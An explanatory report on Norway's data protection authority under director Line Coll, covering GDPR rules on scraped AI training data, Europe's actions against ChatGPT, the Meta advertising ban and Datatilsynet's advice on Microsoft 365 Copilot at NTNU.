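# Line Coll and Norway's data protection authority on generative AI, ChatGPT and privacy

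## Line Coll, her authority and the rules on personal data

Line Coll is a Norwegian lawyer who has directed Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, since 1 August 2022. Datatilsynet dates from 1980 and supervises how companies and public bodies in Norway handle personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Denmark has a separate authority with the same name. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after Coll took office, so generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, has spread almost entirely during her time as director.

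Coll was a partner at the law firm Wikborg Rein when the government chose her as director, according to MLex's *Line Coll new director at Norway's data protection authority* (2022). MLex's *Line Coll named new director of Norwegian data protection authority* (2022) reported that she specialised in technology and digitalisation. Until her appointment on 22 April 2022, she also sat on Personvernnemnda, the board that hears appeals against Datatilsynet's decisions, according to its annual report, *Årsmelding 2022* (2023). Her predecessor, Bjørn Erik Thon, served two terms totalling twelve years. The director's term is six years under Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Hovudinstruks for Datatilsynet* (2024), the ministry's standing instruction to the authority, which would take Coll to 2028. She was still director in July 2026, when the engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad quoted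 her in the news item *Datatilsynet*.

### What Datatilsynet can do

The ministry sets Datatilsynet's budget and reporting duties but may not instruct it on individual cases or professional questions. Most of the authority's daily work does not involve fines. Its staff answer enquiries, publish guidance and run a regulatory sandbox, in which they give selected projects legal guidance and publish the lessons. When someone complains that a company has ignored a request, the authority often starts by sending the company a letter reminding it of its duties. Datatilsynet sent 463 such letters in 2025, according to its *Årsrapport for 2025*, and many cases end with the letter.

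An inspection is the next step up. It can start from complaints, anonymous tips, the authority's own priorities or breach notifications, which organisations must send when the security of personal data has failed. In June 2026, after more than 30 complaints and 100 enquiries, Datatilsynet opened an inspection of the media group Schibsted, which had begun charging readers of its regional newspapers who did not want to be tracked. It ordered the company to document how the scheme complied with the law, as Digi.no's *Datatilsynet åpner tilsyn med Schibsted* (2026) reported. In its inspection of three hotel chains whose guests had faced fraud attempts after booking, the authority planned to start in writing and then visit selected hotels, according to Digi.no's *Personopplysninger på avveie*.

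If Datatilsynet finds a breach, it can reprimand an organisation, order it to change what it does, or fine it. Fines can reach 20 million euros, or 4 per cent of global turnover for a company, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2022*. The authority issues few fines, and they are usually far smaller. In 2024 it issued five, all to public bodies, and the appeals board annulled one that December, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2024*. In 2025 it issued two. It fined the telecoms group Telenor 4 million kroner, which Telenor appealed. It also fined Kristiansand municipality 250,000 kroner. The municipality's website for a children's helpline had promised full anonymity while making data about visitors available to Snap and Meta.

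The exception is 2023, when Datatilsynet acted against Meta, Facebook's owner, and fought the case in court. Fines and coercive fines (penalties meant to force an organisation to obey an order) totalled 95.6 million kroner that year, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2023*.

A low number of fines does not necessarily mean good compliance. In 2025 Datatilsynet found a breach but imposed nothing in 132 decisions, and it imposed a sanction or other corrective measure in only 36. It attributes the low figure to strained resources, because sanctions require longer procedures, which its staff tried to avoid where they could.

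The authority is small for what it has to do. At the end of 2025 it had 65 employees, twelve of them students on quarter-time contracts. Its staffing for the year came to 57.22 full-time equivalents, down from 60.68 in 2022, on a budget of about 87 million kroner. New cases rose from 3,519 to 5,532 over the same period. DFØ, the government's agency for public management, evaluated the authority in *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?", 2024). According to Coll's summary, the evaluators thought the authority achieved a lot with scarce resources, needed strengthening, and could still become more efficient.

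### Where a chatbot meets personal data

Kari is a hypothetical teacher in a small Norwegian town. A chatbot can process her personal data at three points, even if she has never used one.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. AI companies collect much of that text by data scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The text includes an old forum thread in which Kari, under her own name, asked about migraine medicine. Nobody was looking for her when the thread was copied along with everything else.

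Some years later, Kari's head teacher pastes an e-mail from Kari about her sick leave into a chatbot and asks it to draft a friendly reply. Her workplace has now passed her health information to an outside supplier, and what happens to it depends on the supplier's terms and settings.

Then a parent asks the chatbot who Kari is, and it answers that the school once suspended her, which never happened. The model generated a plausible sentence based on which sentences tend to follow others. It has no register in which to look her up. Even a false statement about an identifiable person is information relating to her, so the law on personal data applies to it.

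### The rules that apply to Kari's data

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation that has applied in Norway since 20 July 2018 through the EEA Agreement, the treaty that ties Norway to the EU's single market. Kari is the data subject, the person the data are about. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI company is the controller for the training text, and the municipality that runs the school is the controller for the head teacher's e-mail, even if the municipal administration does not know about the chatbot. The parent at home has no such duties, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activity.

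A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Linklaters (2024), in a guide that the Norwegian firm Wiersholm contributed, lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The AI company has no contract with Kari and has not asked for her consent. In practice that leaves legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's interest against her rights. The municipality has more options, but consent is a poor one for an employer because it may not be valid where one side holds power over the other. Because the e-mail concerns health, a category with extra protection, the municipality must also meet a further condition.

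"Necessary for a contract" also covers less than the phrase suggests. The gym chain Sats required a photograph of every member to stop people from sharing memberships. In 2026, Datatilsynet held that the photograph was not necessary for the contract, because members get in by scanning a card and nobody checks the photograph at each visit (Digi.no, *Datatilsynet irettesetter Sats for bildekrav*, 2026).

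A controller needs more than a legal basis. It must also be transparent, which means telling people what it does with their data, and Kari has no idea that anyone copied her forum post. Data minimisation limits a controller to data that are adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose. The head teacher could have removed Kari's name and diagnosis and got an equally friendly reply, but it is harder for a company that scrapes much of the web to show that it took only what it needed. The invented suspension breaches the principle of accuracy, which requires data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date.

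Kari also has rights. She can demand access, meaning a copy of the data that a controller holds on her, and the controller normally has a month to answer, with two more if the request is complex. She can also demand that the controller correct errors, object to a use of her data, and ask for erasure.

The rights to object and to erasure work together, as a Google case from before the chatbots shows. A person sentenced in 2012 to four and a half years in prison, for gross corruption among other things, wanted Google to delete two search results leading to newspaper articles about the case. Personvernnemnda explained that once someone objects, Google must delete the result unless it has compelling legitimate grounds that outweigh the person's interests. The board voted four to three to let the results stay, with the majority finding that the public's right to information weighed more. Datatilsynet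 applied the same test to Sats, which it ordered to answer every outstanding objection and either stop using the photograph or demonstrate such grounds.

Kari's case looks stronger on the merits than that of the person convicted of corruption, because the public has no interest in a suspension that never took place. But the remedy is harder to carry out. Google can remove one link without affecting anything else, whereas a language model stores what it has learned across a vast number of numerical settings. No single setting contains the sentence about Kari, so nobody can simply delete it.

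The controller must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a risky way. This is an analysis of what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to reduce the risk. Large-scale use of health data, for example, requires one. European guidance lists nine warning signs and suggests an assessment when two or more are present, which Linklaters considers broader than the text of the regulation. If the municipality wanted to give all its teachers a chatbot, it would have to consider e-mails like Kari's in its assessment. If a high risk remained that the municipality could not reduce, it would have to consult Datatilsynet before starting.

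Suppose Kari complains about a technology company with its European headquarters in Dublin. Datatilsynet can receive the complaint but does not decide it alone. The authority in the country of the company's main European establishment becomes the lead authority, investigates, and drafts a decision to which the other authorities concerned may object. For Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, the lead is the Irish authority, and Datatilsynet sends it its views. In 2025 Datatilsynet was an authority concerned in 381 new cross-border cases and the lead in 50, a number raised by 26 complaints from Norway and Finland about the Sats photographs. It also takes part in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's authorities coordinate, but has no vote because Norway is outside the EU. Datatilsynet therefore mostly has to persuade other authorities when a case involves one of the large AI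 companies.

### Coll's outlook in her signed statements

Coll opens each annual report with a signed statement, and these statements are the most regular record of her general views. The ministry that funds the authority requires its director to begin the report with a signed and dated assessment of results and priorities. Coll is therefore accounting to the ministry for the authority's work, and, as one would expect, she argues for the authority's importance.

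Coll was concerned about the pace of digitalisation before the chatbot boom. On 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release, she gave a talk on the proposals of Norway's Privacy Commission. In her slides, *Synspunkter på forslagene fra Personvernkommisjonen* (Coll, 2022), she endorsed the commission's worry that digitalisation was happening at the expense of privacy, and added that privacy had to be brought out of expert circles. In her first signed statement, of 15 March 2023, she did not mention AI. She praised the regulatory sandbox, then a scheme for responsible AI, as a success, but her themes were the war in Ukraine, cyberattacks, schools and the after-effects of the pandemic. Two weeks later Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's handling of Italians' data.

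A year later, Coll gave AI its own passage in her statement of 8 March 2024, which covered 2023. She wrote that AI had become common property, that building and using it requires data, and that very much of this data is personal in one form or another. She called personal data "the raw material everyone wants" and the GDPR "a framework for trust". She argued that people will accept AI, which others describe as a revolution, only if they trust it, that trust depends on lawful and ethical use of their data, and that the GDPR sets out what lawful use is. Organisations that follow it "will achieve trust", she wrote, though she conceded that compliance will not always give quick solutions.

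The weak point in Coll's argument is her claim that compliance leads to trust, for which she gives no evidence. In her next statement she cites a survey in which over 80 per cent of the population said they cared about privacy. This suggests that people would mind a breach, but it doesn't show that they notice compliance and reward it.

By 11 March 2025 the tone was more practical than the year before, when the talk was of a revolution. Coll wrote that nearly every case that reached the authority now involved technology and AI in some way. The authority's work included a sandbox project on an AI assistant at a university and guidance for people who did not want large technology companies to use their data. The government's digitalisation strategy also supported her case by defining privacy as a precondition for success. This was useful to her because the same strategy aims to have the whole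 public sector using AI by 2030.

The statement of 10 March 2026, on the year 2025, repeats much of this almost word for word, including the claim that good privacy is "an absolute precondition" for trust in the digital society. Coll added that, in the current geopolitical situation, Norway must think about innovation and security at the same time, and that developers must attend to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic aims of information security. She also described how AI was affecting Datatilsynet itself. Complaints from individuals had more than doubled, many of them written with AI tools, and the authority was seeking measurable savings from its own use of AI.

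So the central argument hardly changed in three years, while AI went from something for society to prepare for to part of the authority's own daily work. Outside the annual reports, Coll has gone further than asking organisations to follow the rules. In July 2026 she called for a rapid inquiry into stricter regulation of smart glasses with AI, and suggested that sales could be paused in the meantime if the law allowed it. In remarks that Teknisk Ukeblad relayed, she said that merely pointing out that current rules apply was "a bit passive and reactive", and that "we can also ban things" if the rules fall short. The digitalisation minister had already ruled out an inquiry into a ban, and Datatilsynet had not examined whether EEA law would permit one.

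## 2023 and 2024: scraped training data and Europe's actions against ChatGPT

### Italy's order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other users' names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and its board ratified it on 8 April.

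The leak prompted the case, but most of the grounds concerned how OpenAI had built and released ChatGPT. According to *Italian DPA and ChatGPT*, by Brodersen, Bonde and colleagues, the Garante objected that OpenAI gave no information to users or to others whose data it had collected. "More importantly", it saw no legal basis for the "massive collection" of personal data for training. It added that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

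OpenAI blocked Italian users, offered to meet the Garante, and spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the ban, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining the training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never opened ChatGPT. It had to give those people a way to object, and a way to have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, to have their data erased. For its own users' data, it had to stop citing the contract as its legal basis for training and choose between consent and legitimate interests. It also had to ask users their age. The other two conditions were to run a campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, telling people that OpenAI had probably collected their data, and to submit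 a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

ChatGPT was running again in Italy on 28 April. Brodersen and colleagues found the outcome "a touch anti-climactic", because a ban had been reduced to a discussion that was mostly about information. Only one of the nine conditions dealt with the legal basis, which the Garante had called the more important problem. That condition let OpenAI choose the basis and covered only users' data. Kari, the hypothetical teacher whose old forum post ended up in the training text, gained a notice and a right to object. The investigation continued, and it was still unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully have taken her post.

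### Norway's response

Datatilsynet did not issue an order against ChatGPT as Italy had. According to Brodersen and colleagues, it and the Danish authority of the same name said they would follow developments closely, while the Swedish authority had no specific plans to follow up. Web searches turn up no statement by Coll from that spring about ChatGPT or a ban, though she may have made one that they missed. Her signed statement on 2023 discusses AI in general terms and mentions Meta, but not ChatGPT or OpenAI.

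The fullest public criticism from Coll's authority in 2023 came from Tobias Judin, head of its international section, in a July interview for Computer Weekly's *Norwegian data privacy experts sound alarm over generative AI*. The article's first objection to scraping is that companies may not be entitled to collect all that personal data, and it adds that many experts consider the collection unlawful. This is the reporter's summary of what data protection authorities think, not a quotation from Judin.

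Judin started with transparency. Asked whether people know that their data will train a model, he answered, "Probably not." He then turned to data minimisation. He said companies that develop general-purpose models will "invariably" argue that they need "all available data" because the model can be used for just about anything. "This approach doesn't sit well with GDPR," he said. He was also concerned about quality, since web forums contain disputed claims about people, and these are used in training along with everything else. He said a company that was careless at that stage is "stuck" because errors are hard to remove from a finished model.

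His point about minimisation is the most interesting of these. Under the law, what data is necessary depends on the purpose. If the developers' purpose is to make something useful for anything at all, then every sentence on the internet is arguably necessary, and the minimisation principle doesn't limit what they collect.

### The developers' answer: legitimate interests

Private developers usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, since they cannot ask everyone in their data for consent. People do not consent just because something is published openly or because a website lacks a robots.txt file, which site owners can use to tell automated visitors to stay out. Brodersen and colleagues add that people must be able to withdraw consent, and that it is hard to see how this could work for a huge AI model.

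In 2023 Datatilsynet served as a rapporteur for the EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interests as a legal basis, according to its annual report. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in October 2024. On 17 December 2024 it adopted an opinion on AI models, which listed factors to weigh case by case instead of giving a general answer. IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion* reported that the board was already drafting separate guidance on scraping. The board published a consultation draft of that guidance, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, in July 2026. The draft sets out three conditions, all of which developers must meet.

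The developer's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative, which most developers should be able to show. The December 2024 opinion had already given developing a conversational agent as an example of an interest that may qualify. A company that does not yet know how its model will be used should at least state its objective in developing the model, such as whether that objective is commercial or scientific.

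Under the necessity test, the scraping must serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less. Judin's objection concerns this test, and the EDPB only partly agrees with him. It writes that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, but that narrowing the collection instead of scraping a wide part of the internet "may be crucial". The board wants developers to define precise criteria before they start. They should filter out categories they do not need, such as bank transactions and location data, and leave out sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly refuse scraping. During and after collection, they should remove data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and replace real data with synthetic data where feasible.

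A developer may therefore collect a great deal of text, but it has to show that it was selective. The words "equally effective" are hard to apply because a company can reply that its model gets worse with less data or with synthetic data, and an authority would need the company's own experiments to check this.

**Balancing.** Finally, the interests of the people affected must not outweigh the developer's. Kari wrote about her migraine medicine for the readers of a forum, under her own name, years before anyone trained a chatbot on such threads. The subject is private, she did not expect this use, and she has no practical way to stop it. A privacy notice on the developer's website does not by itself mean that she should have expected it. The EDPB counts safeguards in the developer's favour, such as excluding sensitive sources, pseudonymising data, making it easy to object, and reducing the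 risk that the model memorises and repeats its training data. It also concedes that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. An objection is therefore most useful before training, when Kari is least likely to know that her posts will be used.

Because her post concerns health, the developer needs a specific exception on top of the three conditions. The EDPB suggests that an EU court ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, may help a developer that picks up health data incidentally and has taken measures to avoid collecting or spreading it. The developer would have to show case by case that the court's reasoning applies.

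The board is more lenient on Judin's complaint that people don't know. A developer doesn't have to inform each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. In the draft's first example, a developer gathers posts going back twenty years from forums and social media, without direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough. The developer also leaves out pages that identify people directly, which would have kept Kari's thread out of the training data. In the second example, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and e-mail addresses, and must write to each of them.

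By these standards, a company that scraped much of the web without telling anyone would struggle to meet the second and third conditions, while a more selective one might pass. The Norwegian law firm Schjødt had come to a similar view of the early practice. Its *A brief look at privacy and generative AI* argued that the scale of the processing and the lack of transparency together undermine legitimate interests as a basis for training. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law blog Privacy World, credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn it, but criticises the new draft because its requirements do not always take account of this. The criticism is fair, since a company can hardly filter out data it does not know it has. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final text may differ.

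### OpenAI and Meta: two different courses

On 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB launched a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could exchange information on possible enforcement. In its May 2024 report, the task force gave preliminary common views and left findings to the national investigations. It applied the same three conditions to scraping and said that technical impossibility did not excuse breaking the rules.

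A common European position suited Datatilsynet, a small authority that must interpret the GDPR as the others do, but the law did not require it to wait for one. A company has a lead authority only if it has a main establishment in the European Economic Area, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. Each national authority could therefore act for its own residents, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains, so Norway could have done what Italy did.

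That possibility lasted less than fifteen months. OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023 and opened a Dublin office in September. It then told its European users that the Irish company would become the controller for their data on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the change as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. On that date in February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment and became the lead authority. From then on, Datatilsynet could send its views to the Commission, as it does with Facebook.

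Datatilsynet's restraint towards OpenAI looks odd because it acted against Meta in the same year, even though Meta already had a lead authority in Ireland. The dispute concerned behavioural advertising, which Meta targets by tracking what people do on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had long argued that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users, and the Irish authority was inclined to agree. Datatilsynet and others objected, the EDPB found the practice unlawful, and Meta had until April 2023 to comply. Meta changed its legal basis from contract to legitimate interests and continued the practice.

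Datatilsynet asked the Irish authority to intervene. That summer the EU Court of Justice held that Meta could not base this advertising on legitimate interests. The Irish authority reached a preliminary view that Meta was probably breaking the law, but it planned no corrective measures. In July Datatilsynet banned the practice in Norway under an exception for urgent cases, which allows an authority to bypass the lead authority for up to three months. When it became clear that Meta would not comply, Datatilsynet imposed a coercive fine of one million kroner a day. Oslo District Court heard Meta's request for an injunction over two days in August and rejected it on 6 September.

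Datatilsynet then asked the EDPB to make the ban permanent and extend it to the whole EEA. The board agreed in October, the first time such a request had succeeded, and instructed the Irish authority to impose the ban. Meta paid just under 83 million kroner under protest. It continued the advertising on the basis of consent, but Datatilsynet strongly doubted that the consent was valid. Coll wrote in her statement that "it takes courage to stand up to giants" and called the case an important victory for privacy in Norway and Europe, according to Datatilsynet.

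Coll has not publicly explained why Meta got a ban and OpenAI a task force, so any reason is an inference. The most likely is that the law on Meta's advertising was largely settled. Datatilsynet had followed the company for years, the EDPB had ruled against it once, and Europe's highest court had just rejected its new argument. But no court or authority had decided whether legitimate interests could justify training a language model. To act against OpenAI, Datatilsynet would have had to investigate from scratch and defend a new interpretation alone. Meta also had a Norwegian subsidiary that the authority could address its decision to.

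Staff time probably mattered as well. From mid-July to the end of the year, staff recorded 1,708 hours on the Meta case, about what one person works in a year. It was also easier to argue that the Meta case was urgent, because the responsible authority had declined to act. With ChatGPT, Italy had already acted and obtained changes within a month.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In January 2024 it notified OpenAI of suspected breaches and gave it 30 days to respond, according to Digi.no's *Italias datatilsyn*. The Garante published its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), on 20 December, three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models. The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said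 it would appeal, according to SecurityWeek.

The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, and had not carried out the earlier media campaign. It also charged that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before it began training. A company can breach the GDPR by failing to settle on a legal basis in advance, even if a suitable one existed, so the charge did not depend on whether legitimate interests can ever cover scraped data.

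The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 against a bank guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The Garante replied that the breaches it had punished were complete before Ireland became lead authority, and that it had sent the Irish authority the file on those that were continuing. The court rejected this distinction. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, it held that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It found that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed them over a few weeks later.

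Commentators disagree about how much Italy lost. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the judgment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. In Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a critic of the fine's size still considers the underlying findings difficult to contest, because OpenAI had launched without identifying an adequate legal basis. The judgment supports neither OpenAI's practices nor the Garante's findings about them.

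The Italian case suggests what a Norwegian case would have faced. Datatilsynet would have needed a final decision by 15 February 2024, but the first European case on Meta's advertising had taken from 2018 to 2022. The Garante's quick provisional order changed how OpenAI dealt with people in Italy, while the fine, which took another nineteen months to prepare, ultimately had no effect.

### What Ireland has done since

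Other authorities that had opened investigations into OpenAI passed their files to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is now mainly responsible for the question of scraped training data. The only Irish outcome on OpenAI that has surfaced is the settlement of a single complaint, and the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that such a settlement decides little.

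In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used in training, and for its legal ground for using it. They were dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority in October. The complaint reached the Irish authority in April 2024, and that authority wrote to OpenAI in September. OpenAI then supplied a copy of the personal data it held and explained that it also uses publicly available information from the internet. It said that it has no index linking its training text to individuals. It said it can search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, and had found no trace of the complainant's, but that such a search cannot find every passage about a person. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training.

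The complainant had told OpenAI that they were still unhappy, but did not reply when the authority later asked whether they accepted the outcome. The authority treated the complaint as withdrawn and signed the record in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The record does not include the legal ground OpenAI gave for the training, and the authority did not rule on one.

In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the platform X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that its chatbot Grok had apparently produced. The inquiry concerns what a model generates, and legislation may settle the legality of scraping first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would clarify that AI training is a legitimate interest, according to PPC Land.

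## From 2024: advice to Norwegian employers and public bodies

Norwegian employers were already using AI models while European authorities argued over how companies had trained them. As controllers, these employers are responsible for the data their staff enter, even if the supplier runs the whole service.

In March 2024, Datatilsynet decided how to approach such employers. Its *Strategi for arbeidet med kunstig intelligens* (2024) sets four goals for the authority's work with others and five for its own organisation. The authority planned to offer practical guidance, choose sandbox projects on problems that many organisations share, and give priority to inspections that affect many people or set a precedent. It would also use AI tools itself, partly because they can save a small authority time and partly because its staff would learn from using them.

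The strategy contains almost no direct advice to employers, but they could easily copy one of its internal goals. Datatilsynet was to write a routine setting out which AI tools its own staff may use, what for, and what information they may share with them. With such a routine, Kari's head teacher would have known whether to paste her e-mail about sick leave into a chatbot. More detailed advice followed in November 2024, a month before the EDPB's opinion on AI models, from a sandbox project with a university.

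### The Copilot project at NTNU

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), whose main campus is in Trondheim, has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. It wanted to know whether a large public organisation could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft also uses the name Copilot for a separate chatbot that answers general questions and normally has no access to an organisation's files.

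NTNU ran a pilot with three kinds of task: collecting material and drafting text at the start of a study, writing minutes of meetings, and handling cases by e-mail. It published eight main findings in June 2024. Datatilsynet examined what the law required and published its conclusions in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) ("Copilot with privacy glasses on"). As far as it knew, no other supervisory authority had assessed Copilot against the GDPR. Datatilsynet left out some large questions, including Microsoft's own role under the regulation and data transfers outside the EEA.

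The university concluded that it was not ready to give Copilot to everyone, partly because its information was not in good enough order, and chose to begin with selected roles. Datatilsynet supported this and wrote that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, but "not for everyone and not for everything".

The main reason is how Copilot finds information. When an employee types a request, Copilot searches the e-mails, documents, calendar entries and chats that the employee has permission to open. It sends the request, along with any material that looks relevant, to a language model, which writes the answer. Datatilsynet calls Copilot a "clone" of the user because it has the same access as the user.

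But employees can often open files they were never meant to see. Someone may share a personnel folder with the whole organisation by mistake, and it can stay open for years because nobody notices. At the University of Oslo, all employees could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments of them. In its breach notification, the university pointed out that staff would have had to search for the files or find them by chance. Datatilsynet accepts that this is usually a relevant argument, but considers it much weaker where staff have Copilot, which can find an obscure file in seconds in reply to an ordinary question. It also said that errors of this kind are very common.

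An organisation therefore has to correct its access rights before it switches Copilot on. It also has to keep a complete record of what it uses personal data for and label documents that contain sensitive data. NTNU came to see introducing Copilot as more of an organisational and information management project than an IT project. E-mail was the hardest part. In the version NTNU tested, an organisation could block Copilot from Teams chats but not from a user's mailbox, and Datatilsynet thought Microsoft should add a setting for mailboxes. Microsoft changes the product often, so the technical details from 2024 may no longer hold. NTNU recommended having an exit plan partly for this reason.

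Datatilsynet was more critical of NTNU's legal work. The university had written one general DPIA for "M365 Copilot in operation" and used legitimate interests as the legal basis for all of it. Datatilsynet objected that Copilot is a means, not a purpose. Writing minutes and answering applicants are separate uses of personal data, each with its own purpose and possibly its own legal basis. NTNU's assessment therefore did not meet the GDPR's requirements for a DPIA, although its 41 suggested measures were useful groundwork.

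NTNU had argued that it was not practicable to justify the relevance of every piece of data a user could access. Datatilsynet answered that this should become possible by starting from a concrete task. That works well for meeting minutes, but less well for a general assistant, because each employee in effect chooses a new purpose with every request. Datatilsynet recognised this problem and recommended clear rules, training and checks afterwards. It conceded that it had no definitive answer to how an employer can keep old e-mails from being used for purposes nobody had in mind when they were written. NTNU thought it "utopian" to expect its some 70,000 users to follow routines.

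As a general rule, Datatilsynet ruled out using Copilot for tasks that have people or their data at their core, and it wanted a very high threshold for using it in decisions by public authorities. It singled out personnel management as especially risky. NTNU had found that a user could ask Copilot to assess a colleague's behaviour and performance, which would hardly have a legal basis.

Copilot also stores employees' requests and its answers in a hidden folder in the mailbox, which certain administrators can search. A Norwegian regulation forbids employers from monitoring how employees use electronic equipment, unless the purpose is to run the network or to uncover security breaches. Datatilsynet thought the ban probably covers this log, since Copilot is built into the programs that people use all day and the log can reveal a great deal about how they work. An employer might still keep a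 log to maintain the quality of the service, which could fall under the exception for running the network.

### A DPIA for meeting minutes

Datatilsynet gave internal meetings as one example, and the same reasoning applies to a staff meeting at Kari's school. If the municipality wants Copilot to write the minutes, its DPIA must describe the planned use, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people involved, and set out measures against those risks.

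**The description** begins with the purpose, which is to document the meeting's decisions. Until now, a colleague has noted who was present and roughly what they said, and saved the minutes where those who need them can read them. With Copilot, Teams records and transcribes the whole meeting, so the municipality also processes voices, tone and manner of speaking. Copilot draws on the calendar invitation and related documents, and with some settings it shows who spoke, when, and for how long.

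To show that this is necessary, the municipality must assess how much its minutes improve and whether it could reasonably get equally good ones in a less intrusive way. There is little reason to record everyone if a colleague already writes half a page in ten minutes, but more reason if the meeting is long and involves many decisions. The municipality should also consider a narrower tool, such as one that only transcribes speech and cannot search other files. Datatilsynet recommends looking at this kind of alternative.

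The natural legal basis is the municipality's public task. Datatilsynet considers that efficiency can sometimes be part of the purpose under that basis. Consent would not work here even without the imbalance of power, because Kari can consent only for herself, not for the pupil two colleagues start to discuss.

Copilot could credit Kari with a proposal she argued against, in a sentence so well written that nobody questions it. If someone mentions her sick leave, the transcript will include it, though a human note-taker would have left it out. If the head teacher then saves the transcript in a folder that all employees can open, Copilot may find the remark a month later, when a colleague asks which classes need a substitute.

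The municipality can limit the tool to meetings about timetables and purchases and leave it off when participants discuss staff or pupils. It can inform participants in advance, switch off the overview of who spoke, and delete the recording and transcript once someone who attended has corrected the minutes. Datatilsynet also advises labelling text that generative AI has helped to write, and testing the tool first if the test has a legal basis. All these measures must be in place before the first recording. If the risk is still too high, the municipality should probably keep its human note-taker.

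One DPIA can cover similar meetings at all the municipality's schools, but not the use of Copilot to answer parents' e-mails, which involves different people, different data and a different purpose. Datatilsynet therefore recommends introducing Copilot one role at a time.

### What the school inspection found

Few municipalities have worked this thoroughly. In spring 2025 Datatilsynet sent questions to 50 of them about digital learning tools in schools, and then visited four. The inspection covered tools ranging from digital textbooks to Google Search, YouTube and the exercise app Strava. It did not focus specifically on generative AI, but the municipalities would need the same routines to assess a chatbot.

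Datatilsynet's *Funn fra tilsyn med personvernet i skolen* found that several municipalities let head teachers or individual teachers choose tools. Many had too narrow an idea of what personal data is, so they left hundreds of tools out of their records or assessments. Many also saw a tool's use of Feide, the education sector's common login, as a sign of good privacy, although a login doesn't show what the supplier does with the data afterwards. Most municipalities had done too little to prevent suppliers from using pupils' data for their own purposes. Municipalities that shared an IT service with their neighbours were more likely to have written routines and qualified people.

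Commenting on the results, Coll said free services often carry a high risk because pupils see advertising and the company collects their data for commercial purposes. "Children's privacy is under pressure," she said. In her signed statement for 2025, she called the findings alarming.

The inspection supports her concern about routines, but it does not show how many pupils were harmed, because Datatilsynet asked about duties and procedures. It also did not cover private employers. Of the 55 inspections Datatilsynet carried out in 2025, 54 were in the public sector, and the authority wrote that it would have liked to do more in the private sector.

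Datatilsynet (2025) then notified all the country's municipalities of a larger inspection, in which each would have to answer general questions about how it secures personal data. The authority would then demand documents from a selection of municipalities and visit some of those. Kristine Stenbro, who heads its inspection section, said that basic security often fails and that some systems' login procedures are too weak, according to Kommunal Rapport's *Alle kommuner kontrolleres om hvordan personopplysninger håndteres* (2026). An intruder who gets past a weak login could also use any AI assistant that searches on behalf of the logged-in user.

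### Shadow AI in meetings and browsers

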